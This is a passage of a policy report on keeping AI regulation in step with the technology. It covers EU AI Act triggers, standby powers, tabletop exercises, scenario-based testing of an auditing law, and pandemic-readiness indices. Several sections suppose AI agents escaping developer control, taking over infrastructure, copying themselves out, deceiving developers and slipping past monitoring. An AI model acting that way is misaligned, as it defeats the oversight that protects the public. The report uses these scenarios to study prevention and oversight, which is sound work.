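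A threshold on training compute can become too loose as algorithms improve and too strict as developers use more compute. *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations. The Centre for Future Generations cites estimates by Epoch AI that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁵ model two years later with a ninth of the compute, well below the threshold. The compute used for training has also grown four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a developer that started at a tenth of the threshold would cross it in under two years, perhaps with a model that no longer stood out. The Commission can also designate a model because of its capabilities, which helps with powerful models below the threshold if someone tests them.

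Benchmarks can become outdated faster than compute thresholds. In July 2025 the best AI system solved about 5 percent of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent of a corrected version in September 2026. A rule that applied to any model scoring above 50 percent would have covered no models at first, and 14 months later it could not have distinguished between the strongest models.

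Some legal definitions don't cover the point at which risk arises. The AI Act focuses on "placing on the market", as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out. That focus made sense when a model could hurt people mainly through its customers, but it fits badly with accidents during internal tests. The Act applies before release in one respect, because developers must notify the Commission once they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. But this notification doesn't control what the model does inside the company.

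Rules about outcomes last longer. The Digital Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. Negotiators agreed to the ban on 7 May 2026, and it applies from 2 December, 209 days later. It covers systems built for this purpose, and systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material because the developer hasn't taken adequate precautions. Precautions are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work. Better image generators won't make the rule obsolete, because developers will have to improve their filters too. But a company can't be sure in advance that its filter is good enough.

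### Triggers based on what a model can do

Lawmakers can make a duty start when a model shows a given capability, so that they don't have to guess when it will arrive. Frontier developers already have such triggers in their own policies. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes them as firm commitments to halt or withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards. That description no longer fits Anthropic, which in February 2026 dropped its pledge to pause. Because a company can rewrite its own trigger, a trigger in law is worth more, provided someone can measure the capability and act on the result.

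EU law provides a way to restrict a model based on a measurement. Suppose the Commission wants to keep some models off the market until their developers add stronger safeguards. The restriction would apply to any model that can complete at least half of a set of hacking tasks that each take a professional eight hours. Testers give a new model 20 such tasks, and it completes 12.

The scientific panel of 60 independent experts sends an alert under Article 90, and the AI Office evaluates the model under Article 92. The Commission may then talk with the developer before asking it to restrict the model under Article 93.

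If the alert takes two weeks, the evaluation six and the dialogue four, the restriction comes 84 days after the test. If hacking ability doubles every 89 days, the newest models could handle tasks of about 15 hours by then. To have the restriction ready when models reach eight hours, the Commission would have to set the trigger at a little over four hours. If the doubling time were 7 months, a trigger of about six hours would be enough. So setting a trigger still requires a forecast, though an error about the next three months usually matters less than an error about the next three years.

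The test can also mislead. A model that would succeed at 40 percent of all such tasks should stay below the trigger, but on a test of only 20 tasks it has a 24 percent chance of completing ten or more by luck. A more dangerous model with a true rate of 60 percent has a 13 percent chance of completing fewer than ten and missing the trigger. With 100 tasks, the two errors fall to about 3 and 2 percent. But the larger test costs more, because one professional would need 800 hours to complete 100 eight-hour tasks once.

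If the trigger fires too early, a company holds back a harmless model. Mengesha points out that false alarms also damage a trigger's credibility and build pressure to relax it. If the trigger fires too late, harm can accumulate unnoticed. Firing too late seems worse for a capability that could kill many people, which is a reason to set the trigger low and make the first consequence mild, such as a closer evaluation rather than a ban.

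A trigger may also miss an incident that doesn't fit its categories. One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself, so nobody knows how dangerous it is. He proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, power grid operators and government agencies would file plans for such cases in advance. Each organisation would state what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. Some might post a bond they would lose if they failed to act.

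The registry could reveal conflicts between plans. A cloud provider might plan to shut down every server in a region where a rogue agent was running, while a hospital there planned to move its emergency records onto those same servers. It would be better to discover this by comparing the plans than during an emergency. But companies have reasons to keep their plans vague, since a precise plan limits what their managers can do and helps regulators and rivals predict what they will do.

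### Powers that exist before an emergency

A *standby power* is a legal power created in advance that officials can use once a stated condition is met. Governments can enact it during a quiet period, when there is time to argue about it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) say governments should have such powers for an AI crisis and define the conditions for using them beforehand. Officials could then demand data quickly, restrict an AI system temporarily and call on other countries' experts.

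The EU's power to restrict a model illustrates that such a power needs working institutions as well as a law. The member states and the Commission were supposed to have the AI Act's governing bodies in place by August 2025. Yet when the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced the start of enforcement a year later, the scientific panel, whose experts can raise the alarm about dangerous models, had only recently held its first meeting. If a dangerous model had appeared that spring, the panel might not yet have met.

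A standby power can fail because its drafters imagined a different emergency, as the dispute over applying export controls to Fable 5 showed. It can also fail because the technical means to carry it out don't exist. Chatham House recommends that developers build in "circuit breakers", which block certain dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which shut a system down. Neither can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Officials who have never used a power may also hesitate to use it, particularly if they expect blame for a false alarm.

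### Delegated rules and expiry dates

A legislature can also let an agency change the details of a law. The Commission can raise or lower the AI Act's compute threshold through a delegated act, without proposing a new law. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend that by another three under Article 97. A change could therefore take effect within about half a year of the Commission's decision, whereas the Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If capability doubles every four months, it would still grow 2.8 times in that half year.

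The Commission can change only what lawmakers thought to delegate. It can move the 10²⁵ threshold but can't use that power to extend the whole Act to models that never leave the laboratory. Delegation also requires an agency with the expertise to know when a threshold has become wrong and the confidence to change it when companies complain. In California, by contrast, the Legislature has to find time to pass every change to SB 53's definitions.

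An *expiry date* deals with rules that nobody gets round to reviewing, because the rule lapses on a fixed day unless lawmakers renew it. The European Commission's delegated powers have a weaker version. *Article 97* grants them for five years from August 2024, then extends them automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission has to write a report before the five years end, but the powers continue even if everybody ignores it.

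At a doubling every four months, five years would bring 15 doublings, or growth by a factor of more than 32,000. This is not a forecast, but it suggests how little anyone can say now about which threshold would make sense in five years.

A strict expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider the rule, but they may be busy with something else. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks expired on 30 September 2025, as a budget dispute shut down much of the government. Congress revived it only in November. A lapse like this is acceptable for an emergency restriction, because a government that still needs the restriction should have to say so. For a basic safety duty, it would be better to require a review and keep the rule in force until lawmakers replace it.

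### Agreements drafted before a crisis

International rules usually take longer than national ones, because every government can refuse to join. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that the United States and China will accept binding limits on AI under present conditions. They expect a crisis to change this, just as the 2008 financial crisis led to tighter international rules for banks. So they advise governments to draft agreements now and wait for an opportunity to sign them.

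Chatham House gives the example of the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, so negotiators already had a text to work from. Chatham House draws three requirements from such cases. Governments should settle the main obligations and the outline of enforcement in advance. They should write the agreement in parts that they can adapt to the actual crisis, and be ready to use existing bodies to enforce it, since a new one would take time to set up.

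Kigali suggests that a draft can survive a long wait, but it is weaker evidence that one can work in an emergency. The gases did their damage over decades, and countries added the amendment to a treaty they already trusted. The response to the Chernobyl accident is a closer comparison. Countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the reactor exploded in April 1986, and it entered into force a month later. The drafters could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published the year before. But the convention only requires governments to tell each other about accidents, and they would probably have needed much longer to agree on limits to nuclear power.

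A prepared agreement can still go unused. Governments may disagree about what caused the crisis, as they did over the origins of COVID-19, or each may see the other side's weakness as a chance to get ahead. Wilkinson and colleagues admit that crises have reliably produced some kind of governance, but not reliably good governance. That is a reason to have a decent draft ready, since frightened governments may otherwise sign a bad one.

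### Using AI to speed up the agency

Officials could use AI to keep up with AI development. An AI system might compare a developer's new safety framework with the old one and list every weakened promise, or sort a thousand incident reports so that staff read the worst first. This would mostly shorten the time officials take to notice a problem and decide how to respond.

AI would speed up the rest of the process less. Suppose an agency needs 40 weeks to change a rule: 16 for reading evidence and drafting, and 24 for public consultation and the period for objections. If AI halved the time for reading and drafting, the total would fall by one fifth, to 32 weeks. Even if AI did that work instantly, the change would still take 24 weeks.

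An agency also needs staff who can tell when the AI tools have missed something, so the tools don't replace the technical expertise that the Centre for Future Generations wants throughout government. The agency would be unwise to let a developer's model review that developer's own safety documents. Companies will have these tools too and may use them to send the agency far more pages, so reviews could take as long as before even if officials read faster.

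### What speed can cost

If the EU had passed the Commission's 2021 proposal within six months, the AI Act would have had no special rules for general-purpose models. Lawmakers could add those rules because they were still debating the Act when the technology changed. Slow procedures also give more people a chance to object. A large developer has a team of lawyers who can respond to a two-week consultation, while a patients' group run by volunteers may not hear about it until it has closed.

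Powers that can be used quickly are also easier to abuse, and declaring an emergency is a familiar way to bypass a parliament. Chatham House would therefore subject emergency AI powers to public scrutiny, limits set by judges and strict transparency rules, so that they stay under democratic control.

Such checks take time, but many can begin after a measure takes effect. An emergency order, for example, can lapse after 14 days unless a judge extends it. This works best for measures that officials can reverse. A permanent licensing system would shape the whole industry, so it should go through the slower procedure, with checks before it takes effect. A company can permanently lose customers during even a short suspension, so the law might also provide compensation if the regulator had no reasonable grounds.

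A trigger published in advance also gives developers some protection from retaliation. An official who wanted to punish a company for its criticism would have to wait for the company's model to fail a test that every other developer's model also had to take. But this protects the company only if the official doesn't control the test.

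## Rehearsing decisions in exercises and written scenarios

A standby power or a published trigger helps only if officials can agree during a crisis that it is time to use it. They can practise such decisions in a *tabletop exercise*, in which participants play decision-makers facing an invented crisis. People who propose policies can do something similar on paper by writing out, step by step, what would have to happen for the policy to work.

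### How a tabletop exercise works

The best-documented exercises on advanced AI use a format called "The Day After", from the American research organisation RAND. RAND used it to study the spread of nuclear weapons before applying it to information warfare, as RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* recounts. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe the version for AI, which takes two hours and needs no preparation from its 10 to 16 players. It usually runs like this:

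1. The players take roles, typically as members of the committee of senior officials who advise the US president on national security. One speaks for the Treasury, another for the military. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting.
2. An expert briefs them on a crisis 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. They can ask questions, but the briefing may leave out something as important as who is responsible.
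3. The players discuss options that their staff have supposedly prepared, and recommend a course of action to the president.
4. The story moves on, usually for the worse. After a second briefing, the players have to make another recommendation.
5. The facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decision. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to see what might have prevented it.

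Notetakers record what the players argue about, what they wish they had and which plans they ask for. Analysts then compare the notes from several runs of the same scenario.

An exercise works only if it makes people decide. In an ordinary meeting, officials can postpone a hard question by asking for further study, and nobody finds out that it has no answer. Suppose a health ministry rehearses the failure of an AI system that schedules surgery in 40 hospitals. The facilitator announces that the system has begun cancelling urgent operations and asks who will switch it off. The deputy minister assumes that she can. Her lawyer thinks only the regional health boards can, because they signed the contracts. The official who deals with the boards agrees with the lawyer but doesn't know which hospitals use the system. A surgeon objects that switching it off everywhere would cancel even more operations.

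Within ten minutes the ministry has learned that it may lack the authority to act, that it has no list of the affected hospitals, and that its advisers disagree about what to do. It could fix the first two problems within weeks, long before a real failure.

An exercise can't show how likely a crisis is, because the designers chose the crisis. The players' choices are also weak evidence of what a real government would do. If groups were evenly split over an option, four runs would still all agree one time in eight by chance. A shared scenario and briefing can also push every group toward the same choice. Girven, one of the RAND researchers, describes the aim of the exercises as "not prediction but preparedness".

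### A crisis over a state-backed model

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, report on exercises held in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers.

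The scenario concerned FlowGPT, a frontier model that the ministers' own government had funded and publicly backed. Criminals had begun using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Ministers could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this was much less useful once criminals could download a substitute.

The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a more routine operational problem, when they should have been responding, because nobody had agreed in advance how many attacks, or how severe, would count as a crisis. A threshold could be as simple as "attacks have interrupted care at five hospitals within two days". It would be wrong for some crises, but ministers could overrule it faster than they could work out a good threshold during the crisis.

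The government's investment in FlowGPT made it harder to act against the developer. Ministers would have had to admit that they had supervised the company badly and accept the political and economic consequences of damaging a national asset. They also had no reliable way to assess the model themselves, so they depended on voluntary risk assessments from the developer, which had an interest in understating the risks.

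National agencies had no baseline review of which power stations, hospitals and government systems were most exposed to AI-enabled attacks, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Ministers also had to choose between sharing intelligence about the attacks with a few trusted allies and sharing it widely, perhaps even with adversaries. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

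The officials' priorities after the exercise followed fairly directly from these difficulties. They wanted agreed thresholds, a review of cyber defences, and staff who could evaluate a model without relying on its developer. They also wanted international arrangements that could start quickly and regular information from developers. For public communication, they found specific advice to the organisations most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence.

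Shamir and colleagues point out that public funding and procurement can give a government leverage to get more information from a developer. In the scenario, however, the funding made the government reluctant to act. A government would therefore do better to negotiate a right to test the model before it pays the grant, when ministers can still withdraw without embarrassment.

### The "Day After AGI" exercises

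RAND's American series is about how the US government would handle crises on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Girven, the team had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios when the first report appeared in October 2025. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. Three of the reports, all titled *Infinite Potential*, cover scenarios about a race with China, a rogue AI and an engineered virus.

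*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the race scenario, Two Moonshots. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claims to have already crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

Players often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy regulations. Some also suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Beyond that, players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's, while those more concerned about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

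The disagreement rested partly on facts that nobody in the room could check: whether China's timetable was realistic, whether the American company's claim was true, and whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Players who thought the lead would last wanted to act so fast that the government would have had to bypass its usual procedures, even though it had no way to test their assumption.

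The Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND ran four times in 2025, begins with a huge cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players don't know who did it, and Smith and colleagues found that their preferred responses depended on whom they suspected:

- If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait.
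- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If an AI agent had escaped human control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading.

In the second turn, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are taking over factories. A wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the best response to this news, because the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its urgent help in the same week.

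The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible for the attack. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. But they didn't know which machines were vulnerable or even whether the government could shut down some without shutting down all of them. Many machines had come from abroad, so officials would also have needed help from foreign manufacturers.

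Cibralic and colleagues, drawing partly on five other tabletop exercises, recommend that even small businesses keep an inventory of the AI they use and have a procedure for human staff to override it. Officials could start with these inventories, though they wouldn't include a robot its owner had forgotten.

In the second turn, players wanted ways to attack the rogue agent, from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also asked for backups of essential systems and a prearranged channel to Beijing. One group noticed that the agent had probably compromised the telephone and internet networks that any response would rely on. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and couldn't agree on the role of civilians. Some players thought people might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that crowds would destroy equipment the response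 needed.

Of the 50 players in the report's four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts. One group was mostly junior analysts, and everyone in another had worked in government. Outsiders may think of things that officials miss, but they are less useful for finding out whether a particular department has the legal authority to disconnect a data centre, because they might not notice if it doesn't.

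*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers the largest of the three sets, ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, called Viral Uplift, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

The players' recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or merely made existing attackers more effective. They also debated whether to restrict AI models or pursue the groups seeking biological weapons, and how to improve security without holding back science and commerce. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted stronger intelligence and monitoring of the spread of biological weapons. Early warning is useful even if AI turns out to matter little, because it can also detect a natural outbreak.

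### What the exercises have in common

In the European exercises, Two Moonshots and Robot Insurgency, officials had to judge an AI system without being able to examine it themselves, a problem real regulators also face. Players of Robot Insurgency noted that most of the people who could quickly study the rogue agents worked for AI companies.

Officials also kept wanting relationships they had not built beforehand, both arrangements for working with developers and channels to other governments that they could open at once. Such channels take few resources to set up, but a government can't build trust or compile a list of telephone numbers in the week it needs them.

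These findings carry less weight than the number of sessions suggests, because RAND designed every session. Smith and colleagues assume that American policy on AGI will develop mainly through responses to crises. The exercises begin after the crisis has started, so players naturally ask for faster detection and better plans. They have less reason to discuss how a developer might have stopped the agents from escaping, unless the facilitator asks them to work backwards. An official who read only the lists of requests might spend too much on response and too little on prevention.

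### Races in Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a longer game about the years before a crisis. Players run governments and technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, that compete to build radically transformative AI. It began in 2018 as free-form role-play, and a group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave it more formal rules the following year.

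*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. A race between companies generally developed. The companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it low priority in their own work. Theft of models or the methods behind them was among the most common events. Players usually formed blocs along national lines, with American companies supporting Washington and Chinese companies supporting Beijing.

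In the exercises, several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so there was no single winner. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its system. A bigger lead makes the leader safer in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, but such a lead could be dangerous if the loser can attack.

Players found it hard to cooperate unless a government imposed cooperation, for example through a partnership with its companies. Even when players agreed to slow down and focus on safety, they often deceived one another. Governments were slow to make policy and mostly reacted to events. Disruptions to the chip supply slowed AI development without stopping it and made the world less stable. Still, games with good outcomes almost always involved coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete.

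Gruetzemacher and colleagues based these patterns on a specialist's structured interviews with the three lead facilitators. Facilitators see far more games than any player, but they may remember the dramatic ones best, and an event that happened "often" might have happened in 15 games or in 35. The game is also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risk and begins with conditions that resemble a race, so races would be likely to occur in it.

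The paper reports some of the weaknesses. For example, American players had trouble switching between playing presidents of different parties. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also warn that anyone with access only to public information probably has a flawed picture of what companies and governments are doing. This presumably applies to people who design games too.

The game's facilitators became much more worried that an AI race could lead to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement guaranteed the autonomy of Western states. They may have learned something real about competition, but they had also spent almost 200 hours watching people compete under the game's rules. Their change of mind is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had been watching real governments.

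### An AI agent as the opponent

In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran an exercise with members of two US House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. The legislators played the US government, and an AI agent played the Chinese government. CSIS had trained the agent on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations.

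Each side had a limited number of tokens to divide among ten targets, including ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. A side needed three more tokens than its opponent on a target to win it. The legislators spread their defences widely, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. When the legislators protected the major transport sites, the agent also attacked commercial logistics software, and in the last round it targeted the data used to plan shipments.

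CSIS concludes that an adaptive opponent makes a game more realistic, but part of the result follows from the rules. If each side had 20 tokens and the defenders put two on every target, an attacker who moved second could win any target with five tokens, and so four targets in all. The exercise is more useful as evidence of what the legislators overlooked. They thought of ports and railways as things to defend, but gave less attention to the private software that keeps both working.

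The tokens also had the advantage of giving players a fixed budget, so they had to choose between measures. In an ordinary discussion, players can recommend better cyber defences, more intelligence and stronger infrastructure without saying which they would give up.

### Scenario scrutiny

An exercise tests how people respond to events. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes using a written story to test a policy before anyone adopts it. It comes from the AI Futures Project, which is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI development might go. Under this method, anyone with a proposal writes a plausible story in which it makes the world better. At each step, the writer asks what happens next and whether each person, company or government is doing what best serves its own interests. If a company passes up a profitable way round the rule, the writer has to explain why.

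Some proposals turn out to have almost no content when written out as scenarios. A call for the "democratic" development of AGI sounds attractive, but the writer soon has to decide who votes, on what, and what happens if a company ignores the result. Other proposals stop too early. A plan to beat China to AGI leaves out what the United States would do during the year before China caught up.

Writing a scenario changed AI Futures Project's view of what governments should do first. In the scenario, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development. The group then realised that the two countries couldn't verify the agreement because much of the necessary technology didn't exist, so it added a crash programme to develop that technology.

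A policy can also work as intended without addressing the main danger. One of the group's examples is a law that makes developers liable for harm. Suppose a developer suspects that its best model is working against it, while a Chinese rival is two months behind. The developer may lose control of the model if it keeps using it, but the rival may overtake it if it stops. A liability law might have prevented some careless product releases earlier, but it doesn't resolve this dilemma.

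### An auditing law in ten steps

The method is easier to judge with a full example. Suppose a legislature proposes that every frontier developer must hire an external auditor once a year to check its safety controls. Supporters hope that this will stop AI agents from escaping from companies' test environments. The story might go like this:

1. The bill reaches a committee. Developers would like an audit that is easy to pass, so they lobby for a review of their written policies. The committee has to insist that auditors can enter the test environments and read the logs.
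2. The law takes effect and a developer asks for bids. One firm offers four engineers for 12 weeks. Another offers to check the logs in three weeks for a fifth of the price, and gets the job. Legislators add a minimum amount of testing.
3. The first firm now wins the contract, but two of its four engineers leave for better-paid jobs at a developer. The legislature decides to start with the three largest developers, so that the few qualified auditors don't have to cover ten companies at once.
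4. The auditors arrive on a date that the company has known for months. Staff have tidied up the environments they plan to show. The auditors need a right to choose environments at random, without notice.
5. They stage 200 escape attempts, and the company's monitoring misses 30. The audit firm wants next year's contract, so its partners are tempted to call this "room for improvement". The law has to make them report the figure itself, 15 percent.
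6. The company's board reads the report a week before a product launch. Repairs would take six weeks and a rival is about to release its own model, so the directors accept a promise to fix the monitoring later. The White House Accord leaves the matter with the board, but this law also sends the report to a regulator.
7. The regulator has two specialists, who receive the reports on all three developers in the same week. An official who restricts a company will face angry calls, while one who asks for more information won't. Legislators therefore add an automatic rule. If monitoring misses more than 5 percent of the attempts, the company must keep its agents off the internet until it passes a new test.
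8. The company sues, arguing that the staged attempts were unrealistic. If it could carry on as before during the case, it would have every reason to prolong it. The law keeps the restriction in force and guarantees a hearing within ten days.
9. The company repairs its monitoring and passes. Two months later it trains a more capable model, which the auditors aren't due to see for most of a year. The law has to require an audit for each new frontier model as well.
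10. That summer, an agent finds a flaw in a test environment and starts to get out. The repaired monitoring raises an alarm, and staff stop the agent within minutes.

The audit prevents an accident at the end of this story only because the legislators kept changing the law. The original proposal lacked nearly everything that made the audit work. The three-week review in step 2 would have satisfied a duty to "hire an external auditor".

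The repairs create new incentives. Once developers stand to lose from a result above 5 percent, they will prefer auditors who stage escape attempts that are easy to catch, so someone else would have to design the attempts or choose the auditor. Several of the repairs also cost money or delay harmless work, and a legislature might reasonably reject some of them, knowing what it was giving up.

The story also leaves out developers in other countries. Cibralic and colleagues recommend pressure from purchasers and insurers, which might reach some of them. An insurer that would have to pay for an escaped agent's damage has a good reason to ask for an audit. A purchaser looking for the cheapest model has less reason, so a foreign developer might skip the audit and still find customers. The law would be even weaker in a close race between countries, because a government might keep using a model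 despite an auditor's warning that it was deceiving its developer.

### The dangers of a good story

The AI Futures Project thinks anchoring is probably the biggest risk of its method. Someone who has spent weeks writing one version of the future may plan for that version and neglect others. They may also come to think it more likely than it is, because people tend to overestimate the probability of events they can easily imagine. Each of the ten steps in the auditing story seems reasonable, but if each independently had a 90 percent chance of going as written, the whole story would have only about a 35 percent chance.

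AI Futures Project recommends writing several scenarios that begin differently. If the main danger were the theft of a model rather than its escape, the auditors would have to test locks, passwords and employees' access. A law that mentioned only escape attempts would do little against theft, while a general right to inspect the company's controls would help in both scenarios.

A story also doesn't show which of its details matter. Readers might argue about whether the regulator would have two specialists, when the important point is that an overworked official needs a rule that takes effect automatically. Busy policymakers may not read the story, so AI Futures Project advises adding a short list of the main ideas. Writing in detail can also make an author more confident even though the hard parts are still vague, which is one reason to show the story to critics.

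A reader of the AI Futures Project post objected that leaders often act out of pride or on a whim, citing President Trump's tariffs. The method can allow for this, since AI Futures Project accepts that people don't always pursue their interests well and asks only that the story explain why. But a writer who can explain any convenient decision as a whim can make almost any policy appear to work. It seems safer to allow whims only when they make it harder for the policy to succeed.

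Being able to write a good story about a policy doesn't show that the policy is worth adopting. AI Futures Project compares the story to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A client should reject a builder who has no blueprint, but having one isn't enough to win the contract. For a policy that isn't meant to solve everything, the group suggests asking how much the most likely future would have to change before the policy made a difference.

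Scenario scrutiny tests a single plan, whereas scenario planning explores many possible futures and prepares for each. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, is an example of scenario planning. It grew out of a full-day exercise that CIGI held with the Canadian government's Privy Council Office in spring 2025.

Written stories and live exercises can also correct each other. A single author has to imagine everyone's motives and will usually underestimate the policy's weaknesses. In a tabletop exercise, each player pursues one role's interests, which is why AI Futures Project uses exercises to produce more realistic scenarios. CSIS wants Congress to test parts of its bills against AI opponents while drafting them. For the auditing law, legislators could ask one group to play an audit firm with salaries to pay and another to play a company three weeks from a launch,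 and see how long they take to find a way around step 5.

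## Whether readiness scores and rehearsals predict performance

A ministry that rehearses its response to a cyberattack learns about its weaknesses, but it may still do badly in a real one. Other organisations publish scores that rank countries or companies by readiness. AI has caused too few disasters to show whether these rehearsals and scores predict performance, so the best evidence comes from pandemics and banking, where real crises followed the tests.

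### What a fair check needs

To test whether a readiness score predicts performance, someone has to record the score before the event, measure the outcome afterwards, and compare institutions that faced similar conditions and reported outcomes the same way. Suppose inspectors score 40 fire stations in January, and by December the highest-scoring stations have lost the most houses to fire. The inspectors may have measured the wrong things, but the high-scoring stations may instead serve districts full of old wooden houses, or the low-scoring stations may not report every fire.

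The useful way to evaluate rehearsals is to compare organisations that rehearsed with similar ones that didn't. A good rehearsal can also prevent the failure it predicts. If an exercise shows that a hospital would run out of oxygen in two days, and the hospital buys more, the shortage never happens and the exercise looks alarmist.

### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, two months before the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of unexplained pneumonia cases in Wuhan. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index scored 195 countries on 140 questions about how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, the state of their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and wider risks such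 as political instability. The average score was 40.2 out of 100. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*, compared the scores with reported COVID-19 deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The correlation was 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so countries with higher scores tended to have somewhat more deaths. When the researchers allowed for other factors, the score did not predict either more or fewer deaths, but each extra percentage point in the share of people aged 65 and over was associated with about 10 percent more deaths.

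High scorers weren't much quicker to find the virus either. Among the 26 countries outside China that had reported a case by 20 February, the "most prepared" took a median of 26 days from the end of December to find it and the "least prepared" took 27, though the second group contained only two countries. Air travel from China explained the timing far better than readiness scores did.

These early comparisons were unfair to rich countries, which have older populations and count their dead more completely. Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, estimated that high-income countries reported about 75 percent of their COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021, while sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9 percent. A country with good laboratories and records therefore scored well on the index but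 looked worse in the death statistics.

The result also depended on the date of the comparison. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) compared scores with deaths in the larger EU countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths (−0.55).

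Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023) made the most thorough attempt at a fair comparison in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*. They used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without a pandemic, because these estimates depend less on whether doctors tested for the virus. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if its people had died of COVID-19 at the American rate for their age.

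Suppose two countries each have ten million people, but one has an older population. At American death rates for each age group, the older country would have had 30,000 deaths. It had 15,000, a ratio of 0.5. The younger country would have had 5,000 and had 10,000, a ratio of 2. A simple count of deaths makes the older country look worse, although it did much better given the age of its population.

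Across 183 countries, the correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before this adjustment and −0.39 after it, so higher scores went with fewer deaths, as the designers had hoped. But the index still accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation between countries. The United States had the 41st lowest ratio among 57 high-income countries. New Zealand, 35th in the 2019 index, had one of the four lowest ratios.

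The result is also open to doubt. The main analysis used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out nearly two years into the pandemic, although the 2019 edition gave almost the same result. According to the GHS Index website, some of the researchers came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had an interest in a favourable finding. More seriously, the link disappeared when the team used excess-death estimates from the WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported COVID-19 deaths. Nobody knows the exact death toll in countries with poor records, so how well the index did depends partly on whose estimate is right.

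One category, the "risk environment", was correlated with the outcome in all three sets of estimates. It covers matters such as government effectiveness, inequality and infrastructure. Government effectiveness alone had a correlation of −0.60 with the age-adjusted ratio. The correlation for exercising response plans was only −0.12, which could easily be chance. This suggests that a generally competent government may matter more than a specific plan. It doesn't prove that exercises are useless, because it is much easier to score whether a country held one than whether anybody acted on the results.

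### Exercise Cygnus

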